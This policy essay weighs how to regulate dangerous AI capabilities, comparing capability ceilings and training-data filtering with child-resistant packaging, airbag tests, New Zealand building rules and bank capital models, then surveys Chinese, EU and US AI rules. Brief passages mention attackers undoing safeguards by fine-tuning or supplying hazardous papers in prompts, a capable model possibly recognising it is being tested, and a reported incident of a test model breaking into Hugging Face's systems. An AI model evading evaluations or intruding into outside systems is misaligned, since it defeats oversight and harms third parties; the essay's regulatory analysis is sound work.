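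It may be impossible to satisfy both panels, because a vaccine researcher and an attacker may want the same answer. Caps can work because adults and small children differ in strength and understanding. The packaging law handles hard cases through exemptions. A patient can ask a pharmacist for an ordinary cap, and a manufacturer can sell one size of most non-prescription products in ordinary packaging with a warning label. A company that runs a closed model could likewise give approved laboratories a less restricted version. Exemptions weaken the protection, though. In one study that CPSC cites, 40 percent of the medicines that children had swallowed had not been bought in child-resistant packaging. Exemptions would not work for models with open weights, because anyone could download the less restricted version.

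A test can also undervalue a safeguard that works in an unusual way. Chen, Bello and colleagues gave 108 children ordinary vials, some with a picture that changed as the vial moved. Children who opened the vials took nearly three times as long when the picture was there. Such a design would probably do little to improve a package's result on the official test, because the tester keeps encouraging the children to open the package. Similarly, a test that begins by training away a model's refusals doesn't count the protection they provide, which is fair only for open-weight models.

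### A dummy the size of an average man

The first American airbags had to pass a crash test with a dummy the size of an average man. The rule was a performance standard, so carmakers could choose their own designs, and they made airbags that inflated at a speed suited to a man of that size. Coglianese writes in The Regulatory Review that the airbags protected many people but also killed children and small adults in the front seats, often in crashes that would otherwise have been minor. American standards now require tests with dummies of different sizes.

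Unlike the diesel engines in section 6, these airbags worked the same way on the road as in the laboratory, but the test left out some of the people who would sit in front of them. It may also have encouraged a design that was worse for those people, because the force needed to stop a heavy man can injure a child.

A capability ceiling could fail in the same way if the test represents only one kind of attacker. In experiments by O'Brien and colleagues, filtering failed when someone put a hazardous document in the prompt, and circuit breaking failed after a little fine-tuning. If the test only supplied documents, developers would have reason to choose circuit breaking, which attackers could easily undo by fine-tuning the open-weight models. If the test only used fine-tuning, developers would choose filtering, and an attacker could get help by putting the right papers in the prompt.

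The regulator should therefore test each kind of attack separately and require the model to stay below L on all of them. An average would hide the problem. If a model scored 20 percent against three attackers and 60 percent against a fourth, its average of 30 percent would be under a ceiling of 40. Separate tests do make accidental failures more common. If an acceptable model has a 5 percent chance of failing each of four independent tests, its chance of failing at least one is

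1 − 0.95<sup>4</sup> ≈ 0.19

or 19 percent. The regulator could reduce this by using more questions in each test, at greater cost.

Choosing which attackers to test against is also harder than choosing crash-test dummies. The range of human body sizes is known and changes slowly, but attackers look for whatever the test has missed, and new tools create new kinds of attacker. A list of attackers written into the statute in 2025 could easily have left out someone using an AI agent, a threat that O'Brien's team also underestimated that year.

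### New Zealand's leaky buildings

New Zealand's Building Act of 1991 set broad goals for buildings but provided no reliable way to check whether a building met them. An official review in 1986 had found the old rules inefficient and said they gave builders little scope to use cheaper methods. May (2004), in *Performance-Based Regulation and Regulatory Regimes*, explains that the Act's goals included protecting people's health and safety. A new agency, the Building Industry Authority, had to work out how to verify compliance and publish "acceptable solutions", methods that would count as meeting the standards. Either the local council or a private company could certify a building, and the Act did not require anyone to inspect it during construction.

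In the mid-1990s, new homes began to leak, especially those covered in a particular kind of panel or in synthetic stucco. May cites reports of up to 18,000 affected homes, and Coglianese, writing in 2015, gives up to nearly 90,000 buildings. The expected repair bills forced several large builders in Auckland into receivership. Insurers stopped covering private certifiers, who could not legally work without insurance, and owners sued their local councils.

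One official inquiry, the Hunn report, found that the building code contained too little about keeping out moisture and that there were no approved methods for making a building weathertight. Councils and certifiers did not know how to judge the new cladding, and many certifiers were poorly trained. A parliamentary inquiry put more emphasis on competition. Developers could build where the council was lenient and then choose between the council and a private certifier, which led to what May describes as a race to the bottom.

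May doubts that keeping the old rules would have prevented New Zealand's leaks. Similar cladding leaked in Vancouver and in parts of the United States, where building codes were more prescriptive, but regulators there noticed and responded sooner. Vancouver banned the method until Canada had updated its code. Both New Zealand inquiries supported keeping performance standards, and in 2003 the government introduced a bill to revise the Act. Fixing the faults the inquiries identified required more detail and better checks, which would make the system more prescriptive without bringing back the old code.

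A capability ceiling stated only in words would have the same weakness. *Performance Standards vs. Design Standards* (Montgomery, McLaughlin and colleagues, 2019) divides a performance standard into a requirement in words, a criterion in numbers and a test. A law against releasing any model that "meaningfully helps" someone make a weapon would contain the requirement but no numerical criterion or test.

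Without an agreed test, AI developers could also choose the evaluator most likely to approve their model, and evaluators would compete for their business. To prevent this, the regulator could assign an evaluator to each model and collect the fee from the developer. In New Zealand, damp walls showed that something was wrong, but an AI model that should have failed might show no sign of it until someone used it in an attack.

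### A preference for performance requirements

In 1981 Congress turned a preference for performance requirements in American consumer product law into a restriction. Until then, according to the notes in the U.S. Code, CPSC's safety standards could regulate a product's composition, design or construction, but the agency had to express requirements other than labels, warnings and instructions in terms of performance whenever that was feasible. Congress removed both the reference to design and the words about feasibility. *15 USC 2056* now allows only performance requirements and requirements for warnings or instructions.

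The older wording would suit AI better. Under the 1981 version, a regulator could set a capability ceiling but could never order filtering, even if developers had learned to defeat every available test. Under the older wording, the regulator would have to use a ceiling wherever it had a test that worked, but could require a method such as filtering elsewhere. It should also have to publish its reasons for finding a ceiling infeasible, because it might otherwise choose a method only because methods are easier to inspect.

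### Filtering as an approved method

A regulator can set a limit and also publish a method that counts as meeting it. New Zealand's acceptable solutions were meant to work like this. Montgomery and colleagues give the example of a rule that drivers must be able to see in the dark. Headlights would always be acceptable, but a carmaker could use infrared if that became cheaper.

The equivalency clause described in section 1 makes filtering the requirement, so a developer could keep filtering and still comply even if filtering stopped working. The law could instead set a capability ceiling and let a regulator approve filtering as one way to meet it. If filtering then stopped working, the regulator could withdraw its approval, and the ceiling would still apply.

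CPSC has no approved methods. It does not endorse any package design or accept other tests in place of its own. The manufacturer certifies the product, and anyone who follows the protocol can run the test. This is practical because the test needs at most 200 children and 100 adults for a few minutes each. Testing an AI model against a well-funded attacker costs far more, so an approved method would be more useful for AI, particularly to small developers.

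> *The approved method.* A developer that follows the regulator's published specification for filtering training data is presumed to comply with level L. The presumption applies only to models no larger than those on which the regulator has confirmed the specification works. The regulator shall test a random sample of these models every year and withdraw the specification if it no longer keeps them below level L.

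The specification would have to cover every stage of training and limit the hazardous text that remains, rather than set a fixed percentage, which has the faults described in section 4. It would also have to exclude models built on an unfiltered model. The size limit would be strict at first. Kimi K3.1 Pro has about 400 times as many parameters as the largest filtered model that O'Brien's team tested. The presumption should probably not cover open-weight models yet, even small ones, because an attacker can give them the missing documents.

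Random tests would often reveal that a specification had stopped working. If 50 models rely on it, 5 of them exceed L, and the regulator tests 10, there is about a 69 percent chance that the sample includes at least one of the 5. The tests would also provide results that developers might otherwise never collect, because a company that can comply by filtering has little reason to measure what its model can do.

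The main danger is that filtering would become the only method anyone used. A company that followed the specification would know before training that it could release its model, while one that tried a newer method from section 2 would have to pay for the full test and might fail it after months of work. Lawyers and investors would probably recommend the approved method, and firms that sell filters would lobby to keep it. Montgomery and colleagues similarly argue that equivalency clauses leave firms with extra costs and uncertainty and are unlikely to produce as much innovation as a true performance standard.

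In New Zealand, by contrast, builders used plenty of alternatives, and councils and certifiers approved them without being able to judge them. An AI regulator would have to make the alternative route affordable without making the test easier. It could pay for the first full test of any promising new method and approve several methods instead of one. Each approval could expire after two years unless new tests supported it.

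The regulator could also reduce testing costs by requiring the full test for fewer models. CPSC staff may accept a manufacturer's explanation for not testing every size of package. For a product in five sizes, they suggest testing the first, third and fifth. Similarly, a developer that releases a family of models trained in the same way could test the largest and a few of the others. That would reduce the advantage of the approved method, because developers using other methods would pay for fewer tests.

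## Bank capital and internal models

Since the 1990s, bank regulators have let large banks build the models that measure their own risk, and have used the results to decide how much capital each bank needs as a safety margin. This gives banks more freedom than a maker of medicine bottles, who can choose the design but has to pass the government's test. After the 2008 financial crisis, regulators added simple limits that apply regardless of the models' results. An AI regulator that relied on developers' own evaluations would also depend on companies to measure their own risk, and a filtering requirement might serve as its simple limit.

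### What capital does

A bank funds its loans partly with money it owes to others, mainly depositors, and partly with its shareholders' money, which is its capital. Suppose a bank has lent €100 million, using €92 million from depositors and €8 million from shareholders. If borrowers fail to repay €5 million, the shareholders lose most of their money, but the bank can still repay every depositor. If borrowers fail to repay €10 million, someone else has to cover the last €2 million.

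Shareholders usually prefer less capital, because the same profit is then a higher return on their money. Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021) explain in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* that deposit insurance and the prospect of a bailout encourage banks to borrow more and take bigger risks than is good for society. Regulators therefore set a minimum capital requirement.

### From fixed weights to banks' own models

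In 1988 the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, a group of regulators from the main financial centres, agreed the first international minimum for bank capital, known as Basel I. It gave each broad type of asset a risk weight between 0 and 100 percent. A bank multiplied the value of each asset by its weight, added up the results to get its risk-weighted assets, and needed capital of at least 8 percent of that total. An ordinary company loan had a weight of 100 percent, so a €100 loan required €8 of capital. *The dog and the frisbee* (Haldane and Madouros, 2012), a Bank of England speech, says that the agreement was only 30 pages long and that a banker could do the sums on paper.

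Basel I gave a loan to a struggling company the same risk weight as a loan to a strong one. The riskier loan earned more interest and needed no extra capital, so banks had a reason to prefer it. In 1996 the Committee let banks use their own models to calculate capital for trading losses, and in 2004 Basel II extended this to loans. Under the new approach, a bank estimates the probability that each borrower will default within a year, and the Committee's formula converts that estimate into a risk weight. In the advanced version, the bank also estimates how much it would lose if the borrower defaulted. Haldane and Madouros think that letting banks use their own models removed the "regulatory backstop" that Basel I had provided. The number of calculations a large bank needed to work out its capital rose from a handful to several million.

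After the crisis, the Committee added two limits that depend much less on banks' estimates. The leverage ratio requires capital of at least 3 percent of a bank's total assets, however safe they are. The output floor, agreed in 2017, limits how far models can reduce a bank's requirement:

risk-weighted assets = the larger of (total from the bank's models) and (0.725 × total from standard weights)

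### One loan book, two models

Two hypothetical banks hold identical portfolios of €1 billion in unsecured company loans. The standard risk weight of 100 percent would require €80 million of capital. The chance of default is 0.54 percent under Bank A's model and 0.38 percent under Bank B's. The table uses the risk weights that Behn and colleagues calculate for these probabilities.

| | Bank A | Bank B |
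|---|---|---|
| Estimated chance of default in a year | 0.54% | 0.38% |
| Risk weight | 76% | 65% |
| Capital required by the bank's own model | €60.8 million | €52.0 million |
| Capital required with the output floor | €60.8 million | €58.0 million |
| Capital required by the leverage ratio alone | €30.0 million | €30.0 million |

The floor reduces the gap between the banks from €8.8 million to €2.8 million but doesn't establish which model is right. If Bank B's model is right, the bank now has €6 million more capital than the formula requires. If Bank A's is right, Bank B is still €2.8 million short.

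The leverage ratio makes no difference here, but it would if a bank's model rated the loans as nearly riskless. At a default probability of 0.06 percent, the formula requires only about €19 million, so the leverage ratio would raise the requirement to €30 million even without the output floor. In practice the output floor applies to a bank's portfolios combined, so a bank can still understate the risk of one portfolio if its models produce conservative estimates for others.

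### How banks rated the same borrowers

Real banks disagree in much the same way. For the Basel Committee's *Regulatory Consistency Assessment Programme (RCAP)* (2013), 32 large banks rated borrowers from a common list of 46 governments, 77 banks and 1,287 companies. Each bank gave estimates only for borrowers to which it was exposed, so it used the same estimates in its own capital calculations.

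The banks mostly agreed on which borrowers were riskier, but not on how risky they were. The Committee then calculated how much each bank's capital ratio would change if it started at 10 percent and the bank switched to the median risk weights for these kinds of borrower. The ratio would change by less than one percentage point for 22 of the 32 banks, and by about two points, up or down, for the most extreme banks. An earlier exercise on trading assets had found a similar spread.

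When the Committee compared banks' actual loan books, up to three quarters of the variation in average risk weights came from real differences in what the banks owned. The banks disagreed most where they had the least evidence. Governments rarely default, for example, and for many of them the middle half of the banks' estimates of how much a lender would lose if they did spanned 25 to 35 percentage points. Supervisors who visited 12 of the banks found that some had filled gaps in their data with expert judgement, or had applied data from medium-sized companies to very large ones. The Committee cautions that an unusual estimate isn't necessarily wrong.

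### What German banks reported

Behn and colleagues could check banks' estimates against actual outcomes using the German central bank's register of large loans for 2008 to 2012, which covers 1,603 banks. Only 45 of these, mostly the largest, had chosen to use their own models. They moved their loans to the new system one portfolio at a time, as supervisors approved each model. During the transition, these banks estimated default probabilities for all their company loans, but the estimates affected capital requirements only for loans they had already moved.

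This made it possible to compare the default probabilities estimated by two banks that lent to the same company in the same year, when only one of them would save capital with a low estimate. The estimates that affected capital were 22 to 29 percent lower than those that did not. For a typical loan, correcting an error of that size would raise the capital requirement by 12.5 to 17.5 percent.

The estimates were also too low in absolute terms. The table divides the loans under the model-based rules into four equal groups by the default probability the bank reported.

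| Reported chance of default | Actual defaults as a multiple of the reported rate | Capital per €100, using reported rates | Capital per €100, using actual rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | About 9 | €1.90 | €6.10 |
| 0.1–0.4% | 4.5 | €3.90 | €7.80 |
| 0.4–1.1% | 2.7 | €6.70 | €9.40 |
| Above 1.1% | 1.2 | €13.50 | €14.30 |

With actual default rates, required capital would have been €34.7 billion, or 76 percent, higher. The formula is steepest for the safest borrowers, so banks gained most by underestimating risk for that group. Some of this pattern would appear even if the errors were honest, because a loan whose risk a bank underestimates by accident is more likely to end up in the safest group. But honest errors should roughly cancel out across all the loans, and the average estimate was too low in every year of the study. The recession doesn't explain this either, since the same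 banks' estimates for their other loans were about right in 2008 and slightly too high afterwards.

Banks with less capital to spare reported lower probabilities of default for the same company, as one would expect if they were trying to reduce their capital requirements. They also charged higher interest on the loans their models rated as safer, which suggests they knew about the risk. The evidence from interest rates is less certain because the researchers had to infer the rates and could do so for only a small part of the sample.

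The banks don't seem to have cheated in any simple way, because their estimates for existing loans did not fall when a portfolio moved to the new rules. The problem was worse in loans made after the reform, perhaps because loan officers had less reason to record bad news that the model's other data did not show. Supervision did not prevent the problem, even though banks had to use a model internally for three years before a supervisor would approve it, and then had to validate it every year. The approved models were even slightly better than the others at distinguishing companies that would default from those that wouldn't.

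### Simple rules and riskier assets

Haldane and Madouros argue that simple rules work better when nobody knows the true probabilities. A model with thousands of parameters can fit noise in its data instead of the underlying risk, and a typical credit model has only 20 to 30 years of data, barely long enough to include one crisis. They looked at about 100 of the world's largest banks, 37 of which failed or needed government help in the global financial crisis. Before the crisis, the risk-weighted capital ratios of these 37 were not significantly different from those of the survivors, but their leverage ratios were lower by a statistically significant average of 1.2 percentage points.

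The usual reply is that a crude rule pushes banks towards riskier assets. A bank that needs €3 of capital for €100 of any asset will earn more on that capital from a risky loan than from a government bond. Haldane and Madouros found some support for this in their own data. Among about 8,500 mostly small American banks, the risk-weighted ratio predicted failure but the leverage ratio did not. They suggest that these banks, which were already subject to a leverage limit, may have responded to it by buying riskier assets. They also suggest that risk weights may work better for simple banks.

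More recent American experience also fits the reply. After regulators relaxed a leverage requirement for the largest banks, Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, said banks were using the extra room to hold more government bonds (Campbell, 2026, *Bowman says eSLR reform has boosted bond market function*). Her statement is only suggestive, because she supported the change and other things also affect demand for bonds.

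A bank can be subject to both kinds of rule, so the two sides disagree less than they seem to. Risk weights discourage it from holding too many of the riskiest assets, and the leverage ratio limits the damage if the weights are wrong. Haldane also wanted structural reform, and offered banks simpler rules in exchange for it, according to Rehm's *U.K.'s Haldane*.

### Models and floors in 2025 and 2026

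American regulators plan to stop the largest banks from using their own models to set capital for loans. *Regulatory Capital* (2026), a bulletin from the OCC, a federal bank regulator, explains that these banks currently have to calculate their requirement with both standard weights and models, then meet the stricter result. That amounts to an output floor of 100 percent. Under a proposal from March 2026, they would use only a more detailed set of standard weights. Banks could still use models for trading losses, with a standard method as a fallback, but Mondaq's *US Banking Agencies Propose Sweeping Overhaul of Capital Framework* reports that the proposal rejects the Basel output floor for those losses.

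Banning banks' internal models would not make capital rules stricter overall. The OCC (2026) expects the March proposals to reduce large banks' capital requirements modestly. A standard's strictness depends on the numbers in it, regardless of who does the measuring. Opposition from Congress, the industry and some Federal Reserve governors defeated an earlier version of the proposals, according to Mayer Brown's *US Banking Regulators Propose Reforms to Capital Requirements* (2026). On 1 December, Bowman told Congress that she expected the Federal Reserve to approve the final rules by the end of the month (Schroeder, *Bowman*, 2026).

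The European Union kept internal models and began to phase in the output floor in January 2025, starting at 50 percent and reaching 72.5 percent in 2030. Until the end of 2032, however, the floor that limits the models also depends partly on their results. A bank calculating its floor can give an unrated company a standard weight of 65 percent instead of 100 if the bank's own model estimates the company's chance of default at 0.5 percent or less. In the example above, Bank A would not qualify because its model is more cautious. Bank B would qualify, and its floor would fall from €58 million to about €38 million, too low to have any effect.

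The United Kingdom also let banks keep using internal models. In January 2025, however, it postponed its version of the rules by a year, to January 2027, partly to see what the United States would do. The EU delayed its new rules on trading losses for similar reasons. Countries that host AI developers could easily wait for one another in the same way.

### Developers' own evaluations

A bank that uses its own model to measure its risk is like an AI developer that designs, runs and interprets its own evaluation, as OpenAI did for gpt-oss. The German evidence suggests that such a developer could produce overly favourable results without anything as blatant as Volkswagen's software. Staff might stop looking for better prompts once the score was comfortably below the ceiling, or dismiss an alarming result as a fluke.

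Both banking studies also suggest that self-assessment is better at ranking risks than at measuring them. A capability ceiling requires measurement, because a model passes or fails depending on whether it exceeds level L. A developer's tests might correctly show that its new model is more dangerous than its last one, yet still place both on the wrong side of L. Comparisons with existing models, discussed in section 3, are therefore probably more reliable, though they don't stop the ceiling from gradually rising.

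An AI regulator could copy the Basel Committee's exercise by asking several developers and independent testers to evaluate the same model. Open-weight models such as gpt-oss would be convenient, since every tester could download them. The exercise would show how much the result depended on the tester, though not which tester was right. If scores ranged from 20 to 50 percent, a ceiling of 40 percent would mean very little until the regulator specified the test more tightly.

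The regulator should also look most closely at models that pass narrowly, since the German banks with the least capital to spare reported the lowest risks. It could also compare what a developer tells the regulator with what it tells others, as Behn and colleagues compared default estimates with interest rates. If a company tells the government that its model is weak at biology but advertises it to drug companies as an expert virologist, the company should have to explain the difference.

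### Filtering as a backstop

The output floor is useful because a bank's models are not supposed to affect the standard weights. Filtering could back up a capability test in the same way. Under the approved method in section 7, developers that filter can skip the test. Here they would have to filter as well as take the test, so that some protection remained if the test was wrong.

> *The filtering backstop.* A developer shall keep the amount of hazardous text used to train a model below a limit set by the regulator, whatever the model scores on the designated test. The limit covers every stage of training, except for text used only to remove or contain dangerous knowledge by a method the regulator has approved. A model that complies with this clause must still stay below level L.

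Even a mediocre filter could be worth requiring. Consider models that would be dangerous if nobody filtered their data, and suppose that an evaluation misses 10 percent of dangerous models. With the evaluation alone, 10 percent of them reach the public. If a filter fails to make the model safe in 30 percent of cases, and the two failures are independent, the share falls to

0.10 × 0.30 = 0.03

or 3 percent. These figures are invented, and independence is doubtful. A very capable model might both work out what the filter removed and recognise that it was being tested. If the evaluation missed only models on which the filter had also failed, 10 percent would still get through. The backstop would therefore help most when a developer had tested carelessly, and least when the model was unusually clever. It would also do less for open-weight models, for the reasons given in section 2.

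A legislature should not exempt developers from filtering when their models score well below L. That would repeat the flaw in the EU's exemption, because an evaluation that scored a model too low would excuse the developer from using the filter, which is meant to protect against faulty evaluations.

The regulator would also have to avoid making the backstop too strict. A compulsory filter as broad as O'Brien's strong one, which removed mostly harmless pages, could make every legal model worse at ordinary biology. Developers might also compensate in ways that a limit on text doesn't cover, such as rewarding a model for solving laboratory problems by trial and error, much as banks under a leverage limit might move into riskier assets. A lighter filter aimed at the most plainly dangerous material would cause fewer of these problems, but researchers would first have to show that it reduced dangerous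 ability enough to matter.

### Stress tests

Bank supervisors also run tests of their own. In a stress test, the Federal Reserve invents a severe recession, estimates how much each large bank would lose in it, and uses the result to set the bank's capital requirement. This resembles a government evaluation of an AI model, because in both cases the firm chooses neither the scenario nor the method.

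In September 2026 the Federal Reserve (2026) adopted changes meant to make its stress tests more open and the resulting capital requirements less volatile. The board voted 6–1 to invite public comment on the scenarios and models every year and to average results over two years (Campbell, 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*). Inviting comment can expose a badly designed test, but it also lets banks learn what to prepare for. An AI regulator could invite comment on its methods and still keep its test questions secret, as section 6 suggests.

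Averaging results across years would be a mistake for AI. It makes some sense for banks, because a bank's requirement can jump when the hypothetical recession used in the test changes, even if the bank hasn't. But if a developer's model scores 30 percent one year and its successor scores 60 percent the next, the average of 45 percent would fall below a ceiling of 50 percent, even though the model released to the public scored 60 percent.

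### Absorbing losses and counting defaults

The comparison with banks is seriously limited because capital absorbs losses but does not prevent them. Bank B's €58 million can cover that amount of bad loans whether the cause is a recession, a fraud or a mistake in its model. This lets bank regulators compensate for poor models by raising the overall requirement, even if they don't know which estimates are wrong. A margin below level L does not compensate for any of the harm if an AI model helps someone carry out an attack. A filter doesn't guarantee a fixed amount of safety either, since nobody knows how much dangerous ability a given quantity of text produces.

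Banks also have long records of defaults against which their estimates can be checked. The 45 German banks had about 66,000 lending relationships in the register in 2008, and more than a thousand of those borrowers defaulted within a year, so researchers could see that the estimates were too low. AI developers' estimates can't be checked this way because no AI catastrophe has occurred. Developers are closer to the position of banks that had to guess how much they would lose if a government defaulted, and the banks disagreed most about those losses.

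A regulator could still build a record of smaller events by requiring developers to predict the result of each trial with novices or test of exploit-writing before running it. After a few dozen predictions, the regulator would know which companies consistently underestimated their models' capabilities and could set wider margins for them. The record would cover only the steps that come before an attack.

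## AI rules in force and proposed

China tells AI companies to filter their training data and sets numerical pass rates for the result, but its standard mainly covers political, discriminatory and commercially unlawful content, not knowledge of weapons. Rules in the European Union, California, New York and Illinois do cover weapons, but they are mainly management-based, meaning that developers choose most of their own methods and limits. Recent American proposals would give the government more control over the limits.

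### China's pass rates

The Chinese requirements first appeared in *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), from TC260, the committee that writes the country's cybersecurity standards. In April 2025 the government issued a revised version as a national standard, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), which took effect that November. The standard, GB/T 45654-2025, is recommended, not compulsory, but it supports the process companies use to register AI services that could shape public opinion.

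The standard requires a developer to check a sample before collecting text from a website, a data supplier or a public dataset. If more than 5 percent of the content is "illegal and unhealthy", the developer may not use that source. The developer has to repeat the check after collection. The standard also requires that "all training data shall be filtered before being used for training", and suggests keywords, classifiers and manual checks. It sets pass rates for both the training data and the model's answers.

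| Test | Minimum sample | Required result |
|---|---|---|
| People check the training data | 4,000 items of each type, such as text or images | At least 96% acceptable |
| Software checks the training data | 10% of the data | At least 98% acceptable |
| The model answers risky questions | 1,000 questions | At least 90% of answers acceptable |
| The model gets questions it should refuse | 300 questions | At least 95% refused |
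| The model gets questions it should answer | 300 questions | At most 5% refused |

The standard lists 31 kinds of unacceptable content. Eight are violations of "socialist core values", such as incitement to overthrow the socialist system, and nine are forms of discrimination. Twelve cover commercial violations and other people's rights, including copyright and privacy. The last two are inaccurate and unhelpful answers in sensitive services such as medicine.

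The two refusal tests work as a pair, like the child and adult tests for medicine bottles. A model that refuses everything would fail, because it must also answer permitted questions on subjects such as China's political system, history, gender and health.

These tests measure behaviour, though, not capability. A model capable of explaining how to make a nerve agent would pass if it reliably refused to do so. The assessors also don't fine-tune the model first, so a pass is no evidence about what people could do with its weights. The requirements apply to companies that offer a service to the public, which is a different activity from publishing weights for download.

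Under the 2024 version, a company could assess itself, but its legal representative and the managers responsible for safety and legal compliance had to sign the report. That makes specific people answerable for a false result, which neither illustrative clause in section 1 does. At Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, the translators of the State Administration for Market Regulation's standard doubt that officials can enforce its stricter parts while Chinese companies compete so fiercely and replace their models so quickly.

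### Why the pass rates would not work for weapons

The 31 kinds of content don't include knowledge of weapons or hacking. An official could probably use the entries on terrorism and national security against a bomb-making manual, but a journal article on how a virus spreads between mammals would probably pass because it doesn't promote terrorism. In 2024 TC260 told companies to pay attention to the risk that AI could "write malware or create biological or chemical weapons", but it attached no test to this advice. The 2025 version omits the chapter that contained this advice.

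Adding weapons to the list would achieve very little, because the pass rates are much too loose for a rare hazard. In the hypothetical corpus from section 1, 100,000 of 500 million documents are hazardous, or 0.02 percent. A random sample of 4,000 would contain about one of them, so the unfiltered corpus would score about 99.98 percent. A corpus that just met the 96 percent requirement could contain 20 million hazardous documents, 200 times as many as the unfiltered one.

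The test of the model's answers has a similar problem. The standard calls for a bank of at least 2,000 questions and allows a model to fail 10 percent of the test. If 50 of the 2,000 questions were about weapons, a model could give a dangerous answer to all 50 and still fail only 2.5 percent. A single limit for all questions is tolerable for rude or biased answers, each of which does limited harm, but weapons questions would need their own limit.

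The 5 percent limit on each source is more promising, because hazardous text is probably concentrated in certain places. If a fifth of the documents in a specialised archive were hazardous, the developer would have to reject the archive before downloading it. But the limit's effect depends heavily on what counts as a source. If PubMed, the medical database from which O'Brien and colleagues took their fine-tuning papers, counted as one source, it would easily pass because most of it is harmless. A data supplier could also get a dangerous collection under the limit by merging it with a much larger harmless one.

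The 2024 version also had an equivalency clause of the kind described in section 1. A company that used measures "inconsistent with this document" could explain them and submit proof that they had the same safety effect. This might have let a developer use the method of Shilov and colleagues, which leaves unwanted text in the corpus but confines what the model learns from it to removable parameters. In the 2025 version's method for assessing training data, each item is marked either compliant or non-compliant.

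### China's advice on weapons data

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework* (2024) recommends something very close to the filtering rule. It advises developers to select training data strictly and keep out "sensitive data in high-risk fields", which include missiles and nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. It doesn't define sensitive data, set pass rates or explain how anyone would check compliance. The national standard that the government issued seven months later doesn't include this advice.

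Sheehan and Singer (2025) report in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* that a second version of the framework, from September 2025, repeats the recommendation but is not binding either. They see control of politically sensitive content as the main reason for China's binding AI rules so far. They also expect China to turn this kind of guidance into binding standards much faster than the United States would. Within four months of the first framework, TC260 had drafted a list of the standards needed to implement it, and some of those standards, on labelling AI-generated content, have already taken effect. A standard on weapons data could follow the same route.

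China Briefing's *China's Draft Standard on AI Application Security Classification* describes another standard in preparation, which would sort AI applications into five security levels. Each application would receive the highest level that applies to it, so low risks in some areas would not offset a severe risk in another.

In the second framework, TC260 also warned that terrorists might obtain weapons knowledge through a model's ability to look up documents. It still proposes excluding the data from training, which would not help much because a filtered model can still use a hazardous paper that someone puts in the prompt. For open-weight models, TC260 proposes only that companies do more to assess how flaws spread from a base model to the models that others build on it. Sheehan and Singer call these measures unsatisfying. The gap is serious because Chinese companies publish models as capable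 as Kimi K3.1 Pro.

### The EU Code of Practice

The EU AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, and a Code of Practice from July 2025 gives them a way to show that they comply. The *Overview of the Code of Practice* from artificialintelligenceact.eu says the code's safety chapter covers a model from assessment before it reaches the market to monitoring afterwards. Each developer defines its own risk tiers, compares its model with them, adds a margin for uncertainty, and proceeds only if it finds the risk acceptable. Filtering training data is one of several mitigations it may choose.

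The Code therefore resembles a ceiling rule in which the developer picks both level L and the test. Like a bank that uses its own risk model, the developer gains from a favourable estimate, but it has more freedom than a bank because the Basel Committee fixes the formula that turns a bank's estimate into a capital requirement. An AI company that expects its next model to be better at biology could define a generous tier in advance. The European Commission would then have to argue that the tier was wrong, with no official figure to compare it with.

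The Code is much more specific about copyright. Developers may collect only web data that they can lawfully access, must obey websites' machine-readable instructions about crawling, and must avoid sites flagged for infringement. So European officials, like Chinese ones, can write detailed rules about training text when they want to. But copyright is an easier case because website owners can use those instructions to keep crawlers away, whereas nobody has labelled the web's hazardous biology in a similar way.

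The AI Act combines management-based regulation with other kinds of rules. Coglianese and Crum see the core of its approach to risky systems as a "continuous iterative process" of risk management, which each company has to design and run. They note that the Act also bans some practices outright, including certain kinds of social scoring, and sets requirements for the "statistical properties" of the data used to train some AI tools.

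### California, New York and Illinois

California and New York enacted laws on the most powerful AI models in 2025, and Illinois followed in 2026. *Toward a Federal Framework*, by the American think tank CSIS, compares these laws with other bills, the EU Code and voluntary schemes. It finds four duties for developers in all of them: writing a safety framework, publishing it (often with parts removed), assessing the risks of their models, and taking measures to reduce those risks. The American laws cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks as well as cyberattacks. They do not require developers to filter their data, and they do not set a maximum score for models.

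Most of this was already common practice among the leading companies, as METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) shows. CSIS concludes that bills have become law when they stayed close to what companies already did, while the most demanding ones have failed. California's S.B. 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely. None of the newer state bills contains that requirement.

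Legislators have disagreed most about outside testing. New York's bill originally required third-party evaluation, but its supporters dropped the requirement after fierce opposition. California's legislators added a similar requirement in July 2025 and removed it before the final vote, so developers there only have to disclose whether they used an outside evaluator. Illinois kept the requirement, and its law could show whether independent evaluators reach different conclusions from developers about the same model.

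Under California's approach, companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence for them, while public bodies check the companies' claims. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, defends this as a way to gather evidence for later policy. AI changes so quickly that early rules could lock in bad methods, but waiting could leave the public unprotected. The history of sulfur dioxide regulation and the speed at which new filtering methods appeared both support the concern about early rules.

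How much evidence the law produces will depend on how detailed the frameworks are. If a company promises only to test its models rigorously, a regulator learns almost nothing that would help it set level L. If the company names the test, the number of attempts, the amount of fine-tuning and the score that would stop a release, the regulator can compare it with other companies, as the Basel Committee compared banks. According to Ziosi, in November 2026 California still had to decide how much detail to require, which companies the law should cover and how officials should sort incident reports.

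### Enforcement up to late 2026

On 2 August 2026, the European Commission gained the power to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. According to Huxiu's *当“未发布AI模型”进入法律视野* (2026), a Chinese legal commentary, the Commission confirmed on 29 August that it had taken its first enforcement step by sending companies formal requests for information. More than 30 companies reportedly received one, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, though the Commission did not publish the full list. A company that gives a wrong, incomplete or misleading answer can be fined up to €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover. In serious cases the Commission can demand changes to a model or restrict its availability in the EU.

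The first requests concerned systemic risk and followed several incidents that summer in which models under test broke into outside computer systems. In one, an OpenAI model got into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market, and OpenAI had never intended to release this model. Huxiu therefore thinks it is debatable whether the Act's duties applied.

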